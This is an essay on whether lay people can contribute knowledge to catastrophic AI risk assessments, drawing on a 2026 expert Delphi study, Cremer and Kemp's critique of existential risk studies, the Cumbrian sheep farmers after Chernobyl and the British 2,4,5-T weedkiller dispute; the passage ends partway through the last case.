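# Lay knowledge and public deliberation in assessing catastrophic AI risk

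## What a catastrophic AI risk assessment contains and who supplies it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Companies, governments and academic researchers try to assess it by identifying hazards, tracing how they could cause harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. Specialists do most of this work. A lay person is someone without recognised specialist training in the matter being assessed, regardless of what they know about it.

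Hardly anyone denies that lay people have a stake in the result of a risk assessment, but there is disagreement about what they could add to it. If they can offer only judgements about what is desirable or which risks are acceptable, specialists can finish their estimate in private and then ask the public what to do about it. But if some lay people know things that the specialists do not, an estimate that leaves them out may be wrong, and a later consultation will not correct it. This is harder to settle for AI than for most risks because no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has experience of one.

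### The parts of a risk assessment

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that can coach users through laboratory work, and assessors worry that it might help someone with no training in biology grow and release a dangerous virus. (The case and its numbers are made up.) The hazard is the thing that could do the harm, here the model's ability to supply practical know-how that normally takes years to acquire. Assessors tend to find the hazards they look for, so their findings depend on framing, the choice of which questions to ask and which assumptions to take for granted. If a team tests the model only on virology, any hazard it finds will be in virology.

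Assessors trace a pathway, the chain of events that leads from the hazard to harm. For a deliberate outbreak, for example, someone has to want to cause it, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory work, and release a virus that spreads faster than health services can contain it. Each step involves factual claims, such as claims about how well the safeguards work, how carefully suppliers check orders, or how quickly a hospital notices an unusual cluster of patients.

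Assessors estimate likelihood by assigning a probability to each step in the chain. An assessor might put the chance that somebody seriously tries in a given year at 20%, that they get past the safeguards at 50%, that they obtain the materials at 10%, that they succeed in the laboratory at 5%, and that the outbreak escapes containment at 20%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the assessor can multiply them: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one chance in 10,000 per year. An error in any one figure changes the result by the same proportion. If the true chance of obtaining the materials is 50%, the estimate is a fifth of what it should be, even if the other four figures are correct.

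Severity is how bad the outcome would be. The same release of a virus could end after ten deaths or spread around the world, so a good assessment gives a range of outcomes with a probability for each. Severity is easy to measure in deaths, but ruined livelihoods, or emergency laws that outlast the emergency, are much harder to place on the same scale. An assessment also has to cover who is exposed. A virus does more damage in crowded housing than in detached houses, and more among people who cannot stay home from work, so an assessor has to know how people live to identify who is most at risk.

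These estimates don't settle whether to release the model. Someone also has to set a level of acceptable risk, because people can agree that the risk is 1 in 10,000 per year and still disagree about whether faster vaccine research justifies it. The last part of the assessment is monitoring, which starts once the model is on sale. The company looks for attempts to misuse the model, health services look for unusual cases, and somebody checks whether the five numbers are still accurate. How well monitoring works depends on who can file a report and whether anyone reads it.

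### An assessment by experts alone

In June 2026 researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the full range of AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which specialists give anonymous judgements over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. It is a form of expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' probability judgements. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

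The hazards came from an existing MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 domains, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Panellists rated only the domains in which they claimed expertise. For each domain, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Between rounds, the researchers circulated the distribution of answers and the panellists' written reasons, and panellists could revise their ratings.

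Under business as usual, the average panellist put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more in 18 of the 24 domains. The estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. With pragmatic mitigation, five domains stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. A panellist who expects a wave of AI-assisted fraud and one who expects a pandemic can both assign probability to this category. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The 10% is therefore not a forecast of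 mass death. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced figures of 0.35% or less for 2030.

A reader also cannot combine the domains' probabilities into one total. If 18 domains each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the domains are not independent. The virus-coaching model, for example, would fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers caution against any single overall figure for this reason in the press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

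The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited specialists in AI risk, who have no proven record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that panellists each judged the field most likely to alarm them. Some panels were small, with only 34 people claiming expertise in environmental harm, one of the five domains that stayed above 10%. The figures are best read as a systematic record of what a certain group of specialists believed in late 2025, which is how the researchers describe them.

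The study covers severity and likelihood thoroughly, but the other parts of an assessment only thinly. Panellists explained their ratings in writing, but they did not have to agree on a pathway, so two people who both answered 20% may have had different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about monitoring or which countermeasures would work. The standard of acceptable risk came from outside the panel. The researchers note that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite guidance from two American agencies that manage dams. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the press release. The comparison is reasonable, but it is also a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and the panel never voted on it.

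Panellists rated seven kinds of actor for vulnerability. The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how far an actor's people and operations interact with or depend on AI) and sensitivity (how much harm the actor would take). AI users and "affected stakeholders", a category that includes consumers, employees subject to AI decisions and members of the public generally, received the highest ratings, with medians of 4 to 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. Panellists gave affected stakeholders only 2 to 3 out of 5 for responsibility, which they placed with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

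The study did not seek out AI users or members of the public as such. One of its four recruitment channels was a public form on which people could nominate themselves, but a screening question excluded anyone without either two years in a relevant professional role or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Every panellist is also a member of the public, and most presumably use AI, but the mix was narrow. Of the 227 panellists whose employer the study lists, more than two thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, yet the panel's task included judging how vulnerable farms, building sites and restaurants are to AI. Of the 211 whose region it lists, two came from Africa.

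In discussing where the panel disagreed, Saeri and colleagues treat responsibility as largely a normative question, but describe who is exposed as "a factual question", which more data might one day settle. If so, the people whom the panel rated most exposed could provide evidence about their exposure, which nobody has yet collected from them. The researchers suggest better representation of stakeholder groups in further work.

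### What an outsider could contribute

In the virus example, a worker at a firm that makes DNA to order might object to the assessment's 10% figure for obtaining materials. She says the firm's software flags suspicious orders, but in busy weeks the night shift approves them without reading them. She is a practitioner, someone who works with the thing under assessment but isn't one of the official assessors. Her factual claim may be false, or true only of her firm, but anyone can check it against the order records. If it is true and typical, and the right figure is 50%, the yearly risk is one in 2,000.

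A hospital cleaner reads the same document and asks why it deals only with people who want to cause an outbreak, and not with a well-meaning hobbyist who follows the model's instructions but is careless with the waste. The cleaner is proposing a change of framing without adding a new fact, and the assessors now have a second pathway to work through, which may turn out to be trivial or larger than the first. Unlike a factual correction, which changes the estimates in an assessment, a change of framing changes which risks are estimated.

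One of the 24 domains in the Delphi study was the welfare of AI systems themselves, the possibility that such systems could come to harm. The severity scale listed ten kinds of harm, all of them to people, their property, their institutions or the environment, so it had no category for harm to AI systems. Panellists therefore struggled to rate the domain, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing. The researchers left the domain out of their charts and warned that its low scores did not mean the experts thought it unimportant.

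The third kind of contribution is a preference. Two neighbours may both accept the estimate of one in 10,000 but disagree about whether to release the model, and no order record will show that either is mistaken. One favours release because they have a child with a rare disease and hope for faster research, while the other thinks no company should be allowed to take such a risk with other people's lives.

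People mix the three together in conversation. "I don't trust that company with this" expresses a preference, but it may also rest on a factual claim, perhaps that the company ignored complaints about an earlier product. An official who records the remark only as a public attitude may lose a claim that someone could have checked.

The habit of treating everything the public says as an attitude rests on the deficit model, the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks scientific knowledge. Sociologists of science popularised the label, mostly to attack the view, and few people apply it to themselves. People who reason this way expect disagreement to shrink as the public learns more, so they treat consultation as a kind of teaching. They would conclude that the DNA worker has misunderstood the screening system, the cleaner has gone off topic, and the neighbour who refuses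 a one in 10,000 risk cannot grasp how small it is.

Lay people do sometimes disagree with experts because they have the facts wrong, and some of their objections dissolve once somebody explains the matter. But the fact that most people know less virology than virologists does not show that this gap explains a particular disagreement. That needs evidence each time, since the worker can know no virology and still be right about what the night shift does. Catastrophic AI risk adds the difficulty that experts have no settled view against which to measure the public's. The Delphi panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a believer in the deficit model could as easily blame ignorance for public alarm as for public calm, depending on which experts he had in mind.

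### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp asked for a different arrangement in *Democratising Risk* (2021), their criticism of existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with human extinction and global catastrophe. Both worked in the field at the time, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticised what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming something more than human, that the right action is the one that maximises total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future often matter most.

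Cremer and Kemp object that these beliefs enter the risk assessment without being stated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers founded the approach, counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. They point out that this definition puts a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. On AI, they object that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* names it the largest existential risk of the next hundred years and then recommends research into safer AI rather than delay, a halt or democratic control. In the terms of the virus example, their objection is about framing, because they argue that the experts' values determined which outcomes and remedies were on the list.

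They asked for four changes. Scholars should study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, and adopt methods from disaster research and climate science, where assessors consider vulnerability, exposure and the dangers of the response as well as the hazard. Most importantly, in their view, the field should include people with more varied ways of thinking and submit its recommendations to democratic judgement. The book chapter version, Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024), keeps the argument for the last change almost word for word.

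The argument in the sixth section gives three reasons. One is that avoiding extinction is a communal project, so anyone who leaves out some people's views owes them a compelling justification. This reason is about fairness and would hold even if the public had no relevant knowledge.

The second reason is accuracy. Cremer and Kemp write that if there is a right path through the long-term future, "democratic procedures will have the best shot at finding it". They cite the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in theory and in simulation that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who built on that result to argue that inclusive democracies should, on average, choose better than the wise few. From this, Cremer and Kemp infer that a more varied field would predict more accurately how extinction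 might happen.

Hong and Page's result is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk. Their simulated agents all search for the highest score on the same problem, and when one finds a better answer, the rest can see that it is better. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such score. If a newcomer has an unusual idea about the danger, the group has no quick way to tell whether everyone else missed something or the newcomer is wrong. The result therefore gives some reason to expect that a varied group will think of more possibilities, but much less reason to trust the probabilities it assigns to them.

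The remaining reason is that democracy works as a fail-safe against extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp think it very unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future, whereas the techno-utopian approach could recommend the trade. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons, and findings that citizens often become more concerned about a subject after deliberating on it. This evidence is empirical, but it mainly describes what voters want and will refuse to tolerate. Cremer and Kemp also take the common complaint that the public is too cautious about nuclear power as a sign that citizens take catastrophe seriously. A critic could reply that this caution also causes deaths if it keeps coal plants running.

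About a third of the reasons, then, concern accuracy, and the public has only a small part in those. To improve accuracy, Cremer and Kemp propose inviting "different thinkers with different values and beliefs into the field", flattening institutions and avoiding conflicts of interest, all of which are reforms among scholars. They give ordinary citizens roles that draw on their preferences, which are to deliberate about the futures they want and to approve or reject recommendations, because citizens will bear the risk. The section gives no case of a lay person correcting a specialist's estimate of a danger.

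## Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

A well-known possible example comes from Cumbria, a county in north-west England. Fallout from the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 contaminated the hill grazing there. Government scientists told sheep farmers how long the contamination would last and how to manage their flocks meanwhile. Their forecast was badly wrong, and some of their advice was useless.

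*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist of science Brian Wynne, draws on more than 50 interviews with farmers, their wives, officials and scientists. It is mainly about why the farmers stopped believing the scientists. The interviews support the claim that farmers corrected the scientists about sheep and grazing, but scientists found the mistake about the fallout themselves. In some later retellings, the farmers understood the fallout better than the physicists did, which the interviews don't support. The farmers also suspected that a nearby nuclear plant had contributed to the contamination, and the evidence for that is mixed.

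### Three weeks, then 26 years

Thunderstorms in the first week of May 1986 washed radioactive caesium out of the Chernobyl cloud and onto the British uplands. Scientists and ministers said that the effects would be negligible. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found that lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open hills where the sheep graze, contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and a similar ban in Scotland followed four days later. The dates of the test and the bans come from *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026) by Anne Nisbet, a radiation protection scientist who has studied alternatives to the restrictions.

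Farmers could tolerate a three-week ban, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. But on 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. In late summer a hill farm has far more sheep than its valley fields can feed, so the farmer has to sell the lambs before the grass runs out. That sale is the farm's only large income of the year. If the lambs stayed, both they and the breeding ewes would go hungry.

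In August the government introduced a scheme called Mark and Release. Inspectors held a radiation counter against each live sheep and painted a mark on those over the limit. Farmers could sell the marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter them until their caesium had fallen. According to Wynne, the price of marked sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear and sold them at a large profit.

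The restrictions at first covered almost 4.3 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock, on 1,670 farms in England, 5,100 in Wales, 2,900 in Scotland and 122 in Northern Ireland. Nisbet rounds the total to 9,000 farms, but her figures add up to nearly 9,800. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), presented to the board of the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over the scheme, also gives the higher number. By August 1990 about nine in ten of the farms in England and Wales were free of restrictions. Only 327 farms in Wales and eight in Cumbria were still restricted when the board considered the matter in March 2012, and the last controls ended on 1 June that year, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*.

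The scientists of 1986 were wrong about how long sheep would exceed the limit of 1,000 becquerels, but the 26 years of restrictions exaggerate how wrong they were about the danger. Wearne told the board that the limit had never marked the point at which meat becomes unsafe. Officials used it in 1986 to cap the dose that people would receive while large numbers of sheep were contaminated, and they kept it long after the numbers had dropped. *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas* (Field, 2011) analysed tests on sheep that had just come off the hill, when their caesium was at its peak. Only four of 78 farms had any sheep over the limit. Field estimated that a heavy eater of lamb from these farms would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a limit of 1 for routine exposure of the public.

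### Why the caesium stayed in the sheep

A lamb loses half the caesium in its body about every 12 days. One that starts at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram is down to 1,000 after a week and about 450 after three weeks. Any lamb that started below about 3,400 would pass within the three weeks. This holds only if the lamb takes in no more caesium, so the forecast depended on clean grass.

Scientists expected the grass to become clean because of how caesium behaves in clay. Rain washes it off the leaves and into the ground, where it sticks to the surface of clay particles (adsorption) and roots cannot take it up. The sheep eat the contaminated grass, new grass grows without caesium, and the animals excrete what they have eaten. This is roughly what happens on lowland clay.

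Caesium stays chemically mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the fells, so roots take it up and the next growth of grass is contaminated as well. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram loses about 87 becquerels per kilogram each day, and if the grass supplies the same amount, its level never falls. The same lamb would lose its caesium on a lowland farm, which is why the buyers of marked sheep made money.

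According to Wynne, scientists had studied the physical properties of upland peat, such as how it erodes and how deep substances sink into it, but not whether caesium stays mobile in it. They applied the result for clay to the hills without realizing it, and discovered the error over the next two years while investigating why contamination stayed high.

Ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had understood the problem and warned the government at the time, but that people who thought like physicists dominated the official advisory bodies. They said this with hindsight, and Wynne treats the question of who knew what as unresolved. If they were right, the government could have avoided the error in its forecast by consulting a wider range of specialists, without asking farmers.

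Retellings often credit the farmers with foreseeing that the contamination would last for years. In *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, an abstract on what the case can teach about governing AI, the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman writes that the farmers correctly predicted years of contamination, perhaps a decade. Wynne's article records no such prediction. The closest it comes is a farmer who complained that the scientists kept "rushing to conclusions" and who thought that nobody knew. Nisbet quotes a Welsh farmer who recalled in a BBC interview that "we were told, and presumed" that it would all be over in weeks or months.

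The farmers had a better sense than the scientists of how uncertain the forecast was, and this had practical value. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs and wait for the caesium to fall. Those who waited paid for extra feed and then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period. A forecast of "three weeks, but we have no measurements from peat" would have let them judge for themselves whether to wait.

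### What the farmers knew about sheep

Wynne's clearest example of farmers correcting scientists comes from an experiment with bentonite, a clay mineral that holds on to caesium. Scientists hoped that spreading it on the fells would keep caesium out of the sheep. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite, tested them at intervals, and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers told them that the fences would ruin the experiment, because fell sheep are used to roaming open hills and lose condition when fenced in. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given.

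Wynne mentions another explanation in a note, however. In their 1989 paper, the scientists acknowledge that the sheep lost weight but suggest that the bentonite may have been the cause, and they do not consider the fences. Comparing fenced sheep on treated and untreated plots could help settle the question. If both groups lost weight, the fences are the more likely cause, but Wynne does not give the weights. The farmers correctly predicted that the sheep would do badly, but the claim that they were right about the cause depends on Wynne's account of why the work stopped. Either way, the scientists should have taken the farmers' objection seriously, since they could have tested it by adding a group of free-roaming sheep to the comparison.

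The mistake about grass is better documented. Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the valley pastures, which were cleaner than the fells. But valley grass is a hill farm's scarcest resource. One farmer said that the extra animals would reduce it to a desert in days, and another said that officials could not grasp that he would be sacrificing the next year's lambs as well. A third remembered an official suggesting that caesium levels would fall when the sheep were eating bought-in feed, such as straw. The farmer had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw. Nisbet writes that the government introduced Mark and Release in response to overgrazing, which supports what the farmers said about the grass.

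Farmers also watched the inspectors at work. One told Wynne's team that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the test one day, and that the inspector retested those sheep and got the number down to three. The inspector had to press the counter against the animal's backside, and sheep jump about. The farmer had noticed a flaw in the method, because retesting only the sheep that failed could lower the number of failures but not raise it.

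Even so, the lenient testing seems to have done no harm. Inspectors also checked carcasses at slaughterhouses, more than 11,000 of them in 1989, and found none over the limit. The scheme also had a safety margin. According to Field, a sheep that passed had at most a 1 in 40 chance of being over the limit, so most sheep that failed were probably under it.

Officials had trouble recognising any of this as knowledge, because nobody had written it down. Hill farmers learn by word of mouth and by working alongside older farmers. The ministry wanted dates, signatures and standard procedures, and its forms had no place to record that two farms in the same valley need different treatment.

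Nearly all these corrections concern the remedies, the experiments and the testing. No farmer corrected the estimate of how much harm eating contaminated lamb would do, which was the question behind the ban. But farming practice did affect that estimate, and for the 2011 assessment the assessors asked Welsh farmers how they fattened their sheep. Wearne reported that at least 67% of the restricted farms moved sheep to improved pasture before sale, which can greatly lower the caesium in the animals. Inspectors had tested the sheep before this move, so the assessors could say that they had probably overestimated the dose.

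Scientists also consulted the farmers about alternatives to the restrictions, but not until 1997, eleven years after the ban. The proposals included compulsory use of improved land, clean feed, and capsules of Prussian blue, a pigment that stops sheep from absorbing caesium from the gut. Farmers and other groups rejected many of them for reasons that, according to Nisbet, included damage to protected landscapes, cost, the difficulty of using some methods on a large scale, and the image of upland lamb as a natural product. Some of these reasons are facts about hill farming and others are preferences about what it should be like, but the participants could reject a bad plan without separating the two.

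### The suspicion of Sellafield

Within three months the government had cut the restricted area in Cumbria to a crescent of about 150 farms. Sellafield, a nuclear complex that stores and reprocesses spent fuel, stood on the coast near the centre of the crescent. In 1957 a reactor at the site, then called Windscale, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine and caesium over much of the same land. Farmers had to pour away their milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret for decades. When officials blamed Chernobyl for the caesium in the sheep, many farmers did not believe them.

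When Wynne's team asked the doubters for their reasons, many of them started talking about the 1957 Windscale fire. The interviewers first thought this was off the point, then realised the farmers were explaining why they discounted anything the nuclear authorities told them. The scientists had also just been wrong twice, first in saying there would be no effects and then in saying the ban would last three weeks, and they had admitted neither mistake.

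The scientists' physical evidence was the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, both of which form in reactor fuel. Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years and caesium-134 in about two, so the ratio rises as the mixture ages. (Wynne's article mistakenly gives less than one year for caesium-134.) Chernobyl's fresh fallout had a ratio of about two to one, while a typical Sellafield sample, from fuel stored for years, had a ratio of about ten to one. Scientists told public meetings that the caesium on the fells had the Chernobyl "fingerprint" and that Sellafield was not to blame.

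This test reliably detects Chernobyl caesium but is less good at ruling out caesium from other sources. If half the caesium-137 on a hillside came from Chernobyl and half from fallout so old that its caesium-134 has decayed, the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 is four to one, which is still closer to Chernobyl's ratio than to Sellafield's. The authorities later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

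The farmers were therefore right that the official account was too simple, but this does not confirm many farmers' belief that Sellafield had been contaminating the fells for years. Weapons tests spread caesium over the whole country, and Wynne gives no separate figures for the tests and the fire. The soil is also a plausible explanation for the crescent. Soil scientists combined a map of the fallout with a map of soils that bind caesium poorly, and found that the most vulnerable area was in the south-western mountains, close to where the restrictions persisted. Caesium from any source would have lingered there. One farmer had noticed that the steam from Sellafield's cooling towers hit the fells just where the hot spots were. Wynne calls the idea apparently unfounded but not unreasonable, since low cloud and mist do deposit radioactive material directly on hillsides.

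The farmers made a stronger point when they asked the ministry for measurements of caesium on the fell tops from before 1986, to check its claim that there had been no significant contamination before Chernobyl. The ministry sent a document with only later data, then some earlier figures from the coastal strip, but nothing from the high fells. Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken measurements there before 1986. The missing data cannot prove the cover-up that the farmers suspected, but the farmers had found that the ministry had no measurements from the fells to support its claim. Testing the fells after the 1957 fire might also have shown how caesium behaves in peat, which would have improved the 1986 forecast.

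The farmers seldom voiced these doubts in public. Sellafield employed about 5,000 people, including their relatives and neighbours, and lamb from beside a leaking nuclear plant would have been even harder to sell. Wynne thinks an ordinary attitude survey would have recorded such people as "don't knows". An assessor who relied on what they said at meetings would have missed both their suspicion and their reasonable request for data.

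When people have nothing else to go on, it is sensible to judge a claim by the record of those who make it. A poor record is a reason to doubt them, but it cannot establish what is true, and relying on it can badly mislead people, as it did some parents during the MMR vaccine scare.

### Uncertified experts, or citizens with other questions

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans used the Cumbrian case to argue about who should have a say in technical decisions. Earlier sociologists had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things relevant to such decisions. Collins and Evans agreed, but thought this left a practical problem. Without some criterion other than qualifications for deciding who may contribute, everyone's opinion on a technical question would count equally.

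Their answer is to sort people by what they can do. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise can talk to people in the field in an informed way but can't do the work. In the art world, a painter has the first kind and a good critic may have only the second. Other people have no expertise in the matter. Formal qualifications are a separate question, since a person can have contributory expertise through experience alone.

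On Collins and Evans's view, the farmers were experts without certificates. They had contributory expertise in hill farming but none in the chemistry of caesium, while the ministry's scientists were trained in radiation but knew little about sheep. The government lacked someone with enough interactional expertise in farming to understand the objection to the fences and redesign the trial. Collins and Evans's definition of expertise also excludes many scientists, because they hold that a qualified scientist who has never worked on the subject in dispute has no more to contribute to it than any other citizen.

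They separate these contributions from political rights. Everyone affected by a decision has a right to a say in it as a citizen or stakeholder, but that right does not make anyone's view of the facts more reliable. Under this scheme, the imaginary DNA worker who knows that the night shift approves orders without reading them would be an uncertified expert, and an assessor would have the same reason to consult her as to consult a virologist.

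Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, objected to this reading of his work. He was replying mainly to a critical review by Darrin Durant, but he also counted Collins and Evans among the critics who had misunderstood him. He wrote that they assumed the public and experts disagree about the answer to the same question, such as how large a risk is. He thinks they more often disagree about which questions matter. In his account, institutions reduce a dispute about a technology to a question of risk, present that choice as part of the science, and then attribute any remaining dissent to the public's ignorance, as the deficit model does.

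He also denied having claimed that the public knows better than scientists. He had claimed that people know more than scientists think they do, and that they know some relevant things better than scientists do. He thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide what a public issue is about, but that this gives nobody a right to settle specialist questions. He avoids the term "lay expertise".

In 1986 the ministry was trying to establish when the caesium in lamb would fall below 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The farmers wanted to know whether their farms would survive until the spring, what had been on the fells before Chernobyl, and who was accountable for it. Even a perfect answer to the ministry's question could have left all the farmers' questions open. In 1988 a local campaign group, Cumbrians Opposed to a Radioactive Environment, also identified a gap in the official list of dangers.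 It told a parliamentary committee that the government's radiation advisers had overlooked sheep meat in the emergency limits for radioactivity they published only a month before Chernobyl. Spotting that omission required no knowledge of caesium, although the group pointed it out only after the accident.

Wynne's later account fits the dispute over the fences better than it fits the rest of the story. That dispute was about a fact, what happens to fell sheep in an enclosure, and his 1992 article praised the farmers' "valid and useful specialist knowledge". Collins and Evans explain the dispute well. They have less to say about the missing measurements, where the farmers asked a good question but did not have the expertise to answer it.

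Both positions also have problems. Collins and Evans can identify the uncertified experts in Cumbria with hindsight, but the officials of 1986 had to identify them in advance and could not recognise undocumented expertise. In practice, the certified experts whose judgement is in question will often decide who counts as experienced. Wynne defends a democratic right to help choose the questions, but he does not show that the answers will be more accurate when more people exercise it. Sometimes they will be. Officials eventually conceded that about half the caesium was older than Chernobyl, and a question about the years before 1986 would have revealed this sooner.

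Under Collins and Evans's scheme, a bus driver in Carlisle who eats lamb but has never kept sheep has nothing to add to the estimate of the danger, and neither does the astronomer next door. After the specialists have finished, both can vote and say whether they accept the remaining risk or think taxpayers should compensate the farmers.

Wynne agrees that she has no standing on how caesium moves through peat. But he would want to hear from her before the scientists design the study, because by the end they will have decided what to leave out. One of the farmers complained that the scientists were testing only the meat and not the people who live on the farms, and she might ask why. Like the hospital cleaner's question about careless hobbyists, hers may lead nowhere, but somebody can check whether it does.

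A newspaper reader can also judge the forecasters. Wynne's 1992 article lists tests that lay people in Cumbria applied to scientists, including whether their predictions come true, whether they take account of what other people know, whether they accept criticism and admit errors, and whom they work for. A reader could have applied the first test in July 1986, when the three-week ban became indefinite, and would have been right to put less trust in the next reassurance. But the test would not have told her that the restrictions would last another 26 years.

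## Farmworkers, Woburn residents and harms missing from official data

Six years before Chernobyl, the Ministry of Agriculture was in dispute with the National Union of Agricultural and Allied Workers, which wanted it to ban 2,4,5-T, a weedkiller that foresters and farmers sprayed on scrub. The ministry's scientific advisers judged it safe if people used it as directed. The union answered that its members often could not use it as directed, and collected reports of illness. Around the same time, residents of Woburn, a town near Boston, noticed that an unusual number of local children had leukaemia and suspected the tap water.

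The farmworkers knew how people really used the weedkiller, so they could challenge an assumption behind the assessment. There was no assessment for the Woburn residents to challenge when they noticed a harm that nobody was counting.

### Safe if used as directed

The herbicide 2,4,5-T was an ingredient of Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in the Vietnam War. Factories that make 2,4,5-T can accidentally produce TCDD, a highly poisonous dioxin. Concern about TCDD ended the herbicide's use in the United States in 1985, according to Katarina Lah's profile of the chemical, *2,4,5-T*.

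In Britain the Advisory Committee on Pesticides, a body of independent scientists, judged whether such products were safe. In July 1978 a minister told Parliament that its advice was "entirely reassuring" and that people could safely use the products "in the recommended way for the recommended purposes", according to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates. The committee's March 1979 review reached the same conclusion with the same condition. In February 1980 a minister stated the condition more briefly, describing the chemical as "not unsafe if used correctly".

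The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a sprayer who follows every direction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm in a season, while one who sprays without gloves on a windy day has a 1 in 500 chance. If three sprayers in ten break the directions, the average risk is 0.7 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.002, or about 0.0006, which is about sixty times the risk the assessor would report. Even if only one sprayer in a hundred breaks them, the average risk is about three times the reported one. Toxicologists can use animal tests to estimate the risk to each kind of sprayer, but not to estimate how many sprayers go without gloves.

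Farmworkers knew about this from practice. A sprayer can wear gloves only if his employer buys them, and can wait for still air only if nobody has told him to finish the field by evening. The sociologist Alan Irwin uses the dispute as an example in *Citizen Science* (1995), a book about how citizens who question scientists come to be labelled ignorant. In his account, the committee assumed that people followed the spraying instructions, and the workers replied that this was often impossible on a real farm.

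Later evidence from other countries makes the workers' claim plausible. US law requires employers to give farmworkers a way to wash off pesticides within reasonable reach. Vermont Law and Graduate School's *Precarious Protection* (2024) reports that the washing supplies are often too far away and that short or non-existent breaks discourage workers from using them. In a survey of farmers in Bangladesh, *Beyond yield* (2024), only 5.1% read herbicide labels to check the dose, suitability and safety of the product, and 69.3% relied on the pesticide shop to choose the product and the dose. British farms in 1980 may have done better, but someone would have had to visit them to find out. In Parliament, ministers defended the chemical by citing animal tests and the committee's reputation.

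### "Not One Minute Longer!"

In November 1979 the agriculture minister, Peter Walker, met the union and invited it to send a paper to the committee. In December he refused to hold an inquiry into the weedkiller, saying that neither the government nor the committee had received evidence to justify one (Hansard, 1979). The union's dossier, *Not One Minute Longer!*, reached the ministry on 12 March 1980. It described individuals who had fallen ill after exposure to 2,4,5-T, and illness in farmworkers' families.

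MPs argued about it the next day. Jerry Wiggin, a junior agriculture minister, said he was "mystified by the rationality" of unions that had stopped their members using the chemical, because they had no proper scientific evidence, according to Hansard (1980). Labour MPs pointed out that Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden had banned it. Wiggin answered that six other countries in the European Economic Community still allowed it, as did Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

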